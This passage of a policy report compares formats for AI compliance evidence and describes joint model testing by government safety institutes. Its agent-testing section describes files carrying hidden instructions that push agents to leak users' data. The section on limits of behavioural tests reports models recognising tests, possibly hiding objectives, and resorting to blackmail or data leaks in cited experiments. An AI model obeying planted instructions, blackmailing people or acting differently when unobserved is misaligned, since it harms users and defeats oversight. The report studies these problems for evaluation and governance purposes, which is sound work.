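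NIST also tries to shape international standards while they are still drafts. In its Zero Drafts pilot, which began in March 2025, NIST collects comments, writes a thorough draft and submits it to a standards organisation as a proposal, which may still change. The first draft is a set of templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST released it in July, with comments open until 16 September. For the second topic, testing and evaluation, NIST began with a detailed outline. If ISO and IEC took up the documentation templates, an American list of fields could become an international one, but only after national bodies voted on it.

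None of this shows that the resulting standards work. A January 2026 NIST report sketches a way to find out whether an AI standard achieves its goals, such as reducing harm and increasing public trust. ISO/IEC 42001 would be a good candidate for such a study.

### The 2026 drafts on evaluation practice

Several newer documents cover how to test AI systems and report the results, which the AI RMF covers in little detail. In January 2026, CAISSI (then called CAISI), the safety institute within NIST, released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. Among other things, the draft covers when benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. NIST (2026) asked for comments from testers and from people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

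A companion document, AI 800-3, is about statistics. Common benchmark practice often relies on unstated assumptions, confuses different measures of performance or fails to quantify uncertainty, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. For example, a score of 90% on 200 questions can be an exact result for those questions or an estimate of performance on all similar questions. A foreign authority will nearly always want the estimate, which needs a margin of error. Another document, AI 800-4, collects current practices and problems in monitoring systems after deployment.

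NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) followed in August as a draft numbered AI 200-2. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it proposes a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of using one test for everyone. This should make tests more relevant to each use, but it could also make results harder to compare across borders, because two organisations that follow the method may produce different tests.

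NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the most recent draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and comments are open until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. A tester can measure it by giving the same task to one group with the system and another without it. Tarnhill has promised not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, so its evidence will include measurements of this kind. With a common method, the AI Office in Brussels could compare Tarnhill's figure with another developer's, though someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

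### One row of a crosswalk

NIST publishes a crosswalk that maps the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 clauses. It maps Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, to B.5.4 and B.5.5. B.5.4 covers assessing an AI system's impact on individuals and groups, and B.5.5 covers assessing its impact on society.

The topics are clearly related, but they require different evidence. For Measure 2.11, Pellam would produce a bias test with numbers. For B.5.4, it would produce an impact assessment, which might describe how the screener could harm women returning from a career break without measuring whether it does. Pellam could attach the bias test to the impact assessment, but it could not send the impact assessment to an authority that had asked for a bias test.

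The crosswalk also leaves out B.6.2.4, on verification and validation, when it covers bias testing, although a bias test arguably belongs there. It does list B.6.2.4 next to Measure 2.5, on whether a system is valid and reliable. The table gives only the titles of the ISO clauses, and the standard itself costs money, so users can't easily settle such questions. The table also refers to the final draft of 42001, so careful users have to check the numbering against the published version.

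Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework with a software toolkit and a checklist organised under 11 principles. Each item in the *AI Verify Testing Framework* gives a desired outcome, a process for reaching it and the evidence to keep, and the company marks the process as completed, not completed or not applicable. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and AI Verify* (2023) is coarser than the ISO crosswalk because it uses one row to map the whole Measure 2 category to fairness items 7.2, 7.4.2, 7.6, 7.7, 7.8 and 7.9 and to items from most of the other principles.

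That row omits the two items in the current framework that are closest to Pellam's problem. Under 7.1, the system's owner chooses a fairness metric and measures how error rates differ between groups. Under 7.5, the owner documents how it chose the metric. The framework lists ten examples for systems that classify people, including disparate impact, which compares selection rates, and true-positive-rate parity, which compares selection rates among qualified applicants. Pellam could complete both items with whichever metric made its screener look better.

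Part of the mismatch is due to age. The 2023 row refers to item 7.4.2, which the current framework does not have. FPF also attributes gaps to the two governments not mapping AI Verify's technical tests, because the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to map them to. A newer crosswalk, NIST (2025), covers the Generative AI Profile.

NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either document fully covers the other. Officials have described these tables more generously. IMDA, the Singaporean agency behind AI Verify, announced that the two frameworks "are aligned". According to the AI Verify Foundation (2025), Singapore's digital minister said that the mapping would make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries. The mapping probably saves Pellam some time, since a compliance officer who has filled in one checklist can see where to look in the other.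 But AI Verify gives no pass or fail mark, so an authority that receives a completed checklist knows only which topics Pellam dealt with. It must read the underlying tests to find out whether they used the authority's metric, on suitable applicants, with an acceptable result.

### OSCAL and the proposal to extend it to AI

Crosswalks connect headings, but NIST also has a format for the evidence itself, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). It records security requirements and assessment results in structured files that software can read. According to *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026), OSCAL is required by FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. The paper describes six kinds of OSCAL document. A catalog lists possible controls, such as locking an account after repeated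 failed logins, and a profile selects the controls that apply to one kind of system. A supplier uses a component definition to describe how its product implements them. The assessment plan sets out what an assessor will test and against which criteria, and the assessment results record the values, the times and whether each control passed. A plan of action and milestones tracks the fixes for anything that failed.

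One proposal would add 16 properties to OSCAL so that it can describe tests of AI. Some define parts of the test, such as the metric, the comparison operator and the threshold. Others state when the test runs, and whether a failure stops the process, triggers a warning or is only logged. Others link the control to a risk, a treatment for that risk and a company policy. The last three, which are the most useful for a foreign reader, record why the company chose the threshold, what remaining risk it accepts and whom it consulted.

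One of their controls, for example, checks whether a credit dataset treats men and women similarly. It specifies disparate impact as the metric and 0.8 as the threshold, with the "Four-Fifths Rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as the justification. Training stops if the check fails.

The implementation is an open-source software library with three layers. In the policy layer, a compliance officer writes the controls in a file. In the evidence layer, a developer adds two commands around the training code, and seven probes record details including the installed software, the hardware, and cryptographic hashes of the data and model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The enforcement layer looks up each metric in a collection of 104 functions, computes it, compares it with the threshold and writes the result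 in OSCAL.

The authors first tested the library on a public German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, using a simple statistical model.

| Check | Result | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the two classes in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Ratio between genders in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio between age groups in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
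| Accuracy of the trained model | 0.795 | Minimum 0.70 | Pass |
| Gap between genders in the model's predictions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The software recorded the age failure as a risk and opened a repair item for it. The training data had been reweighted for gender only, so the age problem remained.

The gender ratio in the data is less clear than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give "positive" rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, with a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. They do not explain why this differs from the table. About 30% of the applicants in this dataset are bad credit risks, so "positive" here apparently means a bad rating. If so, the rates of good ratings are 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, with a ratio of about 0.90. The same data can therefore pass or fail depending on which outcome the tester counts, and none of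 the 16 properties is specifically for recording that choice.

The second test used a ready-made model that outlines organs and other structures in CT scans. It produced 37 rows of results, split by age and gender, but the paper does not give the values. The paper lists the CT system under Annex III of the AI Act, although AI in medical devices falls under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

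The two tests show that the library can produce valid OSCAL files for quite different systems. They don't show that a regulator would accept the files, and the paper describes such recognition as a separate policy step. The library has not been tested on language models, so the evidence doesn't cover Pellam's screener. Cilla Ugarte also founded the company that develops the library, though anyone can inspect the code.

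Two features of the design could cause trouble abroad. Standard OSCAL software ignores properties it does not recognise. This keeps the new files compatible with existing tools, but a foreign authority's software could open a file without errors and skip the threshold and its justification. The files also depend on the paper's own mapping between legal frameworks, which differs from the crosswalk on NIST's website. They link the AI Act's rule on examining data for bias to Measure 2.6, which covers safety in the AI RMF, and they link human oversight to "Govern 6.3", which does not exist in that framework. If two companies' files used different mappings, software could sort identical bias tests under different headings.

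### Bills of materials, signed manifests and safety cases

An AI bill of materials has the narrowest aim of the competing formats. It lists a system's components, such as software libraries, models and datasets, with their versions. The idea comes from ordinary software, and *Position* recounts how such lists spread there through a US executive order and government purchasing rules. The OSCAL library generates a bill automatically, and the one for the credit model lists 12 software dependencies. Pellam's bill would show which Tarnhill model is used in version 4.2, provided Tarnhill tells Pellam when the model changes. If someone found a flaw in that model, authorities in all four markets could look up which products contained the model.

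*Position* proposes a signed compliance manifest, a single file that describes a system's intended use, data, test results, energy consumption and monitoring. Its main example is a tool for screening CVs, tested on 50,000 applications from the EU. For gender, the file gives a difference in true-positive rates of 0.04, with a threshold of 0.05. For age, it gives a ratio of selection rates of 0.82, with a threshold of 0.80. The proposal leaves thresholds to each jurisdiction. The tool is offered in the EU, the United States and Bangladesh, but the example does not identify whose thresholds it uses. An authority that wanted to compare selection rates for men and women could not calculate them from the file.

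*Position* expects that public buyers will start requiring manifests within one or two years, that large cloud providers will agree on a format in about three, and that ISO and IEC may adopt it in four or five. The precedent of software bills of materials makes the first step plausible. The later dates look optimistic because a manifest requires agreement on what to measure, while a bill of materials mostly lists facts.

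A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why traditional safety cases fit AI badly. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, and there is often no correct answer to judge its output against. The company responsible for a system may also not control updates to the model inside it, which is Pellam's position.

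They propose reusable templates with claims, arguments and evidence. Pellam might claim that its screener treats qualified men and women alike. Its evidence would be a bias test, and in its argument Pellam would have to explain why the test applications resemble those that employers receive. They also distinguish types of argument. If nobody can say who was truly qualified, Pellam could use a comparative argument that the screener does no worse than the recruiters it replaces. They envision software to help developers build a case, a validator for governments or accredited assessors, and a registry where oversight bodies can trace changes between versions.

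| Format | Main contents | What Pellam's version would show | What a foreign reader must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | Components and their versions | Which language model the screener contains | How the components behave together |
| OSCAL assessment results | Controls, measured values, pass or fail | Which bias checks ran and how they came out | Whether the metric and threshold fit local law |
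| Signed manifest | Summary of use, data, tests and monitoring | What Pellam declared about version 4.2, and when | Whether the tests were sound |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence | Why Pellam considers the screener fair | Whether the reasoning holds |

A safety case can cite a manifest, which can point to OSCAL results and a bill of materials. Software can compare two bills of materials almost completely. Software can also check that every claim in a safety case has evidence attached, but a person has to decide whether the evidence is convincing, and officials in two countries may disagree.

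### One bias test with two outcomes

Suppose the Californian laboratory tests version 4.2 on 10,000 applications from men and 10,000 from women. The screener forwards 3,000 of the men and 2,100 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.21. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.70. The four-fifths test requires a ratio of at least 0.80, so the screener fails.

Two recruiters who have not seen the screener's scores judge 4,000 of the men and 3,000 of the women to be qualified. The screener forwarded 2,400 of these men and 1,740 of these women, which gives true-positive rates of 0.60 and 0.58. An equal-opportunity test compares these rates, and the screener passes at a tolerance of 0.05 because the gap is 0.02.

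The results differ mainly because the recruiters judged fewer of the women to be qualified. If the recruiters were right, the lower selection rate for women may partly reflect who applied. If they marked women down for career breaks, the equal-opportunity test is based on prejudiced judgements as if they were facts about the applicants. A file can record who made the judgements and how, but it can't be used to establish which explanation is true.

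Pellam could write up the test like this:

```yaml
shared_record:
  system: Pellam screener 4.2
  language_model: Tarnhill model, build 118
  data:
    source: past applications to employers in Canada and the US
    sha256: 5e1c...a904
    qualified: two recruiters agreed, without seeing the score
  counts:
    men:   {applied: 10000, qualified: 4000, forwarded: 3000, both: 2400}
    women: {applied: 10000, qualified: 3000, forwarded: 2100, both: 1740}
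  results:
    - metric: selection-rate ratio, women to men
      value: 0.70
      interval_95: [0.67, 0.73]
    - metric: true-positive-rate gap, men minus women
      value: 0.02
      interval_95: [-0.003, 0.043]
  assessor: independent laboratory, California
  date: 2026-11-16
  signature: 9b7f...21cd

local_decisions:
  - jurisdiction: A
    metric: selection-rate ratio
    threshold: at least 0.80
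    outcome: fail
  - jurisdiction: B
    metric: true-positive-rate gap
    threshold: at most 0.05
    outcome: pass
```

Pellam can send the first block to every market unchanged. It describes the system, the data, the counts and the laboratory's calculations, which are the same in London and Singapore. The counts matter most, because any authority can use them to calculate either metric, or one the laboratory did not consider.

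In the second block, each jurisdiction chooses the metric its law requires, sets the threshold and records the outcome. The laboratory should sign only the first block, because otherwise an authority that added its own threshold would invalidate the signature. Each local decision should include a hash of the shared record so that readers can see which test it refers to.

Some differences between countries also affect the first block. Jurisdiction B may want results by nationality or religion, which AI Verify gives as examples of sensitive characteristics. It may define "qualified" differently or doubt that North American applications are informative about its own job market. Pellam then needs additional tests, because a local threshold alone won't help.

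The intervals show how precise the results are. If the rates were the same but the test covered 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the gap of 0.02 would have an interval of roughly -0.05 to 0.09. The screener would still pass if the authority looked only at the main figure, although the true gap could well exceed the tolerance. The interval for the ratio would run from 0.60 to 0.82, so the failure on that measure would be uncertain too. A jurisdiction's rule should specify whether the threshold applies to the main figure or to the whole interval.

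### When a well-formed record is false

A valid file in one of these formats may still contain a false claim. Pellam could run the test on ten sets of applications and submit only the best result. It could also leave out applicants with career breaks, or label a test of version 4.1 as a test of version 4.2. Software that checks only the file's structure would accept the file in each case.

*Position* concedes this and separates integrity from truthfulness. A signature protects the figures from later changes but does not show that they were right when the laboratory signed them. The paper proposes that an independent auditor repeat the evaluation on the same data, using the hash to confirm that the data has not changed. This would expose an invented result but not a badly chosen test set, because the auditor would use the same applications and get the same misleading answer. An authority worried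 about selection needs its own applications, which Pellam has not seen. The EU's limits on sharing data about ethnic origin might also prevent an outside auditor from receiving the original records, and the auditor could not repeat the test with only a hash.

Honest mistakes are probably more common than fraud. According to NIST, many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. In the credit test above, for example, the OSCAL files passed the official structure check even though the paper gave two different gender ratios. Raw counts offer some protection, because the recipient's software can use them to recalculate every ratio and flag a mismatch. The software can also compare the files Pellam sent to different markets and flag any that leave out an unfavourable metric. Both checks are much harder with a long prose report.

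A signed record also makes false claims easier to pursue. If version 4.2 turns out to reject far more women than the file records, the authority knows who vouched for which figure and when. *Position* describes this as making false claims "provable rather than merely disputable", though it helps only where the law penalises false statements and someone checks them.

A structured format could still make matters worse if officials treated a valid file as proof of the claim it contains. Their software may reject an incomplete record automatically, but a person should decide whether to accept a complete one, at least for high-risk uses. Hardware signatures and cryptographic proofs can add evidence that the test ran on the stated version, but not that the test was a good one. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests a less technical way to safeguard test quality, which is for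 someone other than Pellam to choose and pay the laboratory and have part of its work repeated.

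## Joint testing by the international network of safety institutes

A signed record shows who ran a test, but an authority abroad still has to decide whether its own testers would have got the same result. Government safety institutes have worked on this problem since 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have published three joint testing exercises and a first guide to evaluation practice. Three institutes got different scores for the same model, even on school maths questions, until they compared their code.

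### A forum without powers of its own

The Network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute was its first chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, the members wanted to harmonise their approaches and avoid duplicating work. They also agreed that assessments of AI risk should be reproducible.

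The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations. The Network cannot certify a product, oblige one member to accept another's result, or make a developer hand over a model. The AI Office's power to demand access to a model comes from the AI Act, not from the Network.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "Safety" from its name and the UK became coordinator, but the ten members stayed the same. The new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

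### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives each institute's scores on two of these, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about passages of text, including some that cannot be answered from the passage.

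| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers (%) | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

For the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to their software, which extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. If a law had required a score of 95%, the model would have passed in the US, narrowly failed in the UK and failed in Singapore on their first scores.

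The institutes deliberately prompted the model differently on SQuAD 2.0. The UK and Singapore gave it basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The US had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The US score was more than nine points above the UK's, though neither institute had made a mistake. The US score is closer to what the model can do with a carefully written prompt, and the UK score is closer to what it does with a plain one. An authority that received only a score could not tell which kind of prompt had produced it.

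Only the US ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institutes concluded that they needed native speakers to test other languages properly.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, addressed that problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) gives a full account of the multilingual tests, in which nine members took part. Singapore, with Japan, led the tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts in total into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese,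 Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages covered only part of the set.

A third model graded the responses, and then staff at each institute regraded them in the languages they knew. On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

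The automated grader disagreed with the humans on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and the highest rate was 18.9%, in Japanese. It often accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Japan's detailed figures for 400 prompts show that a grader can rarely disagree with humans and still miss most of the unacceptable responses. For one model, the human graders found 30 unacceptable responses and the automated grader caught 11 of them. The 19 it missed were nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable responses, but they were the only disagreements about acceptability and made up less than 5% of the 400 responses. For the other model, the automated grader caught 41 of 81. An authority abroad should therefore ask what share of the unsafe responses a grader catches, as well as how often it agrees with people.

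Translation changed the meaning of some prompts. In Malay, a prompt about forging handwriting became one about copying it, which sounds more innocent. The Canadian team pointed out that a prompt using T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to test for copyright violations did not work in Canada, because the poem has been out of copyright there since 2016. A country that adopted another's score unchanged would also adopt the legal assumptions behind the prompts.

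Australia and Japan reran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. The main results still come from a single run by Singapore, and Vij and colleagues recommend several runs in future.

The UK led a separate test of Mistral Large's cybersecurity skills, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The test used the 40 tasks of the Cybench benchmark and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. The members agreed on prompts and software at the start, which made the review faster than in the pilot. They also warned readers not to treat the results of either test as a sign that a system was unsafe or fit for release.

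### Testing agents

The third exercise, also in 2025, tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to complete a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the Network's largest so far. Every member except the United States took part, although the cybersecurity tests used an American version of Cybench.

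Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's private data to a stranger. All the tools were simulated.

Averaged across languages, human graders passed the larger agent on about 46% of tasks and the smaller one on about 23%. Two other models also graded the agents and disagreed with the humans on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Both model graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

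Some of the agents' good safety scores probably reflected a lack of skill. The Canadian team found that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and suspected that this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A result from this year's model could therefore mislead an authority about next year's, even if the developer doesn't change the safeguards.

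For the cybersecurity tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier benchmark with 79 tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Small changes to the instructions or tools had no significant effect, and raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected one model but not the other.

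The results depended heavily on chance. On about half of the Intercode tasks (49% for one model and 57% for the other), the model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so another institute that tried each task once could easily get the opposite result on many of them. Faults in the test environment also turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task named a file incorrectly, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

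The members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) studied the published record of each institute's role and found that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise. It found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose this role or lacked the means to do more. An institute that can't run a test itself has to take more on trust when it receives someone else's result.

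### The principles and guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe the method so that others can repeat it, check the results for faults and state how uncertain they are. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately and give the main findings in language non-specialists understand. Evaluators should also choose settings that suit the purpose of the test and consider different languages and cultures.

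The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to prioritise when money is short, which information to withhold, how to test whole systems and not only models, and how flexible a report template should be. A common template would make foreign results much easier to compare. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American account, is more guarded about how much the members had settled. It calls the consensus "preliminary" and promises that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests.

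The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document in July, when its members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds on NIST's draft on benchmarks and advises outside evaluators who use existing tests. One recommendation is to tune prompts and settings on one part of the questions and report results only from a separate part. Otherwise the evaluator may improve the score on those particular questions without learning much about the model's general ability.

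The document does not cover safeguard tests, AI agents, uplift studies or the interpretation of results. This leaves out most of what the second and third exercises measured, as well as two of Tarnhill's most important claims: that its model refuses requests for help with nerve agents, and that it does not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Two institutes could follow the guidance exactly and still test either claim in different ways.

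Three members have since written about the open questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore discusses how to test whole systems, and France recommends running small tests first to see whether a larger one is worthwhile. Canada wants evaluators to be open about their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as datasets on chemical weapons. The Network plans to work on agents next.

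### What a report must record

Two institutes can use the same benchmark and still run different tests. The exercises show why evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the code version and all relevant settings, as the July document recommends.

| What the report must record | Why another institute needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, the company hosting it and whether safeguards were on | Hosts can run the same model in ways that change its abilities |
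| Full prompts and any worked examples | Different prompts moved the SQuAD 2.0 score by more than nine points |
| Length limits and the method for extracting answers | Correcting these raised Singapore's maths score from 89.9% to 96.2% |
| Temperature and similar settings | One of the two models in the cybersecurity tests was sensitive to temperature |
| Number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them | On about half of the Intercode tasks, success varied from one attempt to the next |
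| The grader, its instructions and a comparison with human grading | An automated grader caught only 11 of 30 unacceptable responses in Japanese |
| Version of the test code, tools and environment | One wrong file name caused four of ten attempts to fail |

By this standard, the Network's own reports are incomplete. Seah and colleagues label the tested models A to F, so an outsider can't repeat the agent exercise from the published report. The members may have had good reason to withhold the names, since they wanted to study methods rather than rank products, and they can presumably share the details privately. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the multilingual exercise but don't say which model each score belongs to.

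The agent report also contradicts itself. In its statistical analysis, Model E gets worse as temperature rises, but in its key findings, Model F does. The larger agent's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French section. One team may have left out tasks that the graders could not assess, but the report doesn't explain the difference. An institute that repeated the test and got 60% would not know whether it had confirmed the original result.

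Repeating a test can also mean several things. A second institute can use the full logs to grade the same responses again, which takes fairly little effort and catches grading errors. It needs access to the model to run it again and find out whether the responses were typical. It needs new questions to check whether the finding holds beyond the original test. When the questions concern nerve agents, even regrading requires a confidential channel, because publishing the prompts could aid misuse and let developers train on them.

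### What tests of behaviour cannot show

A repeatable test can still fail to support the claim a government cares about. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that AI rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and cannot cause a catastrophe. A behavioural test shows only what a model does during the test. A model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it recognises a test produces the same test results as a model that has none.

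Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this. Suppose Tarnhill's agent passes all 156 tasks in a safety test. If the tasks are a random sample of what users will ask, and the agent behaves the same way in real use, its true failure rate is below about 2%, with 95% confidence. But an agent that recognises tests may behave differently in real use. Another 10,000 tasks would make the estimate more precise, but it would still describe only the agent's behaviour in tests.

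There is some evidence that models recognise tests. When the agent exercise was run in English, the agent seemed to know that it was in a simulation in at least two cases for the larger agent and five for the smaller. In one, an agent described the task as an exercise with a fictional character but still went ahead with the harmful task, inventing an identity and applying for a social security number, so the case shows recognition but not concealment. Seah and colleagues attribute many of the cases of apparent recognition to unrealistic tools. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and could distinguish tests from real use. In its guidance, the Network tells evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test. It adds that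 a model may recognise one without saying so, and that measuring this is an open research problem.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument about tests is stronger than their argument about the law. They judged what kind of model access is implicitly assumed in 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, but checked only four against the original text. They place California's SB 53 among the worst cases, but under it large developers must describe their risk assessments, not prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company may be able to comply through documentation alone. The greater danger is that officials and the public will read that documentation as proof of safety.

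Defenders of behavioural testing reply that good tests, combined with a careful safety case, can give regulators usable estimates of risk, as they do in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand aircraft failures much better than anyone understands the failures of frontier models. But they agree that behavioural tests are enough for narrower claims, such as that a system's bias stays within a stated limit or that a model has a certain ability. A model that writes a working cyberattack during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Failing to write one is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have held back or the tester may have used a poor prompt.

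Tarnhill can therefore fairly claim that its model refused 99% of a given set of requests, but this figure does not prove that the model will never help anyone make a nerve agent.

Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, for example from probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators rarely have the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. Institutes would also have to check whether two laboratories get the same result from a probe, as they are still doing for ordinary tests.

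### How close members are to accepting each other's results

The Network has no rule that lets one member's test result replace another's. Scale AI, a US company that evaluates models, has advertised a partnership with the US institute in which developers could test a model once and share the results with safety institutes around the world. Sharing results is useful, but each institute can still run the test again.

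Of all test results, members are closest to accepting each other's scores on public benchmarks. After the pilot's debugging, Singapore's and the US's scores on the maths problems were only 0.2 points apart. However, they did this by going through each other's code, so it doesn't show that they would have agreed working separately. The institutes also thought the benchmark was probably too easy to distinguish between good models. In a better trial, two institutes would agree in advance how far apart their scores may be, then test the same model from one written protocol without consulting each other. They would publish both scores, even if they disagreed.

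Members are much further from accepting each other's test results for safeguards and agents. They have no joint guidance on testing safeguards or agents, and automated graders still disagree with people on about a quarter of agent tasks. The Network also has no equivalent of the peer assessment that Common Criteria members carry out before relying on each other's certificates.

Members could accept part of each other's work much sooner. In the joint exercises, Canada and Kenya let Singapore run the models and then graded the responses themselves. The AI Office could likewise grade the responses from a test that Singapore had run on Tarnhill's model, if it received the full logs and could confirm which version Singapore had tested. It would save the cost of running the test and could still apply its own definition of an unsafe response.

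## United States: classified government tests and the White House Accord

Secrecy could be the main obstacle if the AI Office wanted to reuse an American test result as it might reuse one from Singapore. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government assesses the cyberattack skills of frontier models with a classified benchmark, and it has declined to publish the rules under which developers submit their models. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six large companies also promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the Accord does not define who counts as independent.

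### CAISSI's mandate

NIST's safety institute began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now CAISSI because President Trump ordered a change of official terminology from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

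NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute as the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also writes guidelines with the rest of NIST and helps industry develop voluntary standards. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced in May 2026 that several leading developers had agreed to give the institute access to models before release.

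CAISSI also assesses foreign AI, including whether systems from "adversary" countries contain backdoors. It has assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026.

The last item in the mandate matters most to regulators abroad. CAISSI represents US interests internationally to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and works with NIST staff to ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards. An official in Brussels who reads a CAISSI report on Tarnhill's model has to remember that the same office is supposed to resist European rules it considers too burdensome. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it gives the official good reason to ask for the full logs and regrade some of the responses. CAISSI could supply the logs because these evaluations are unclassified.

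### How Executive Order 14409 works

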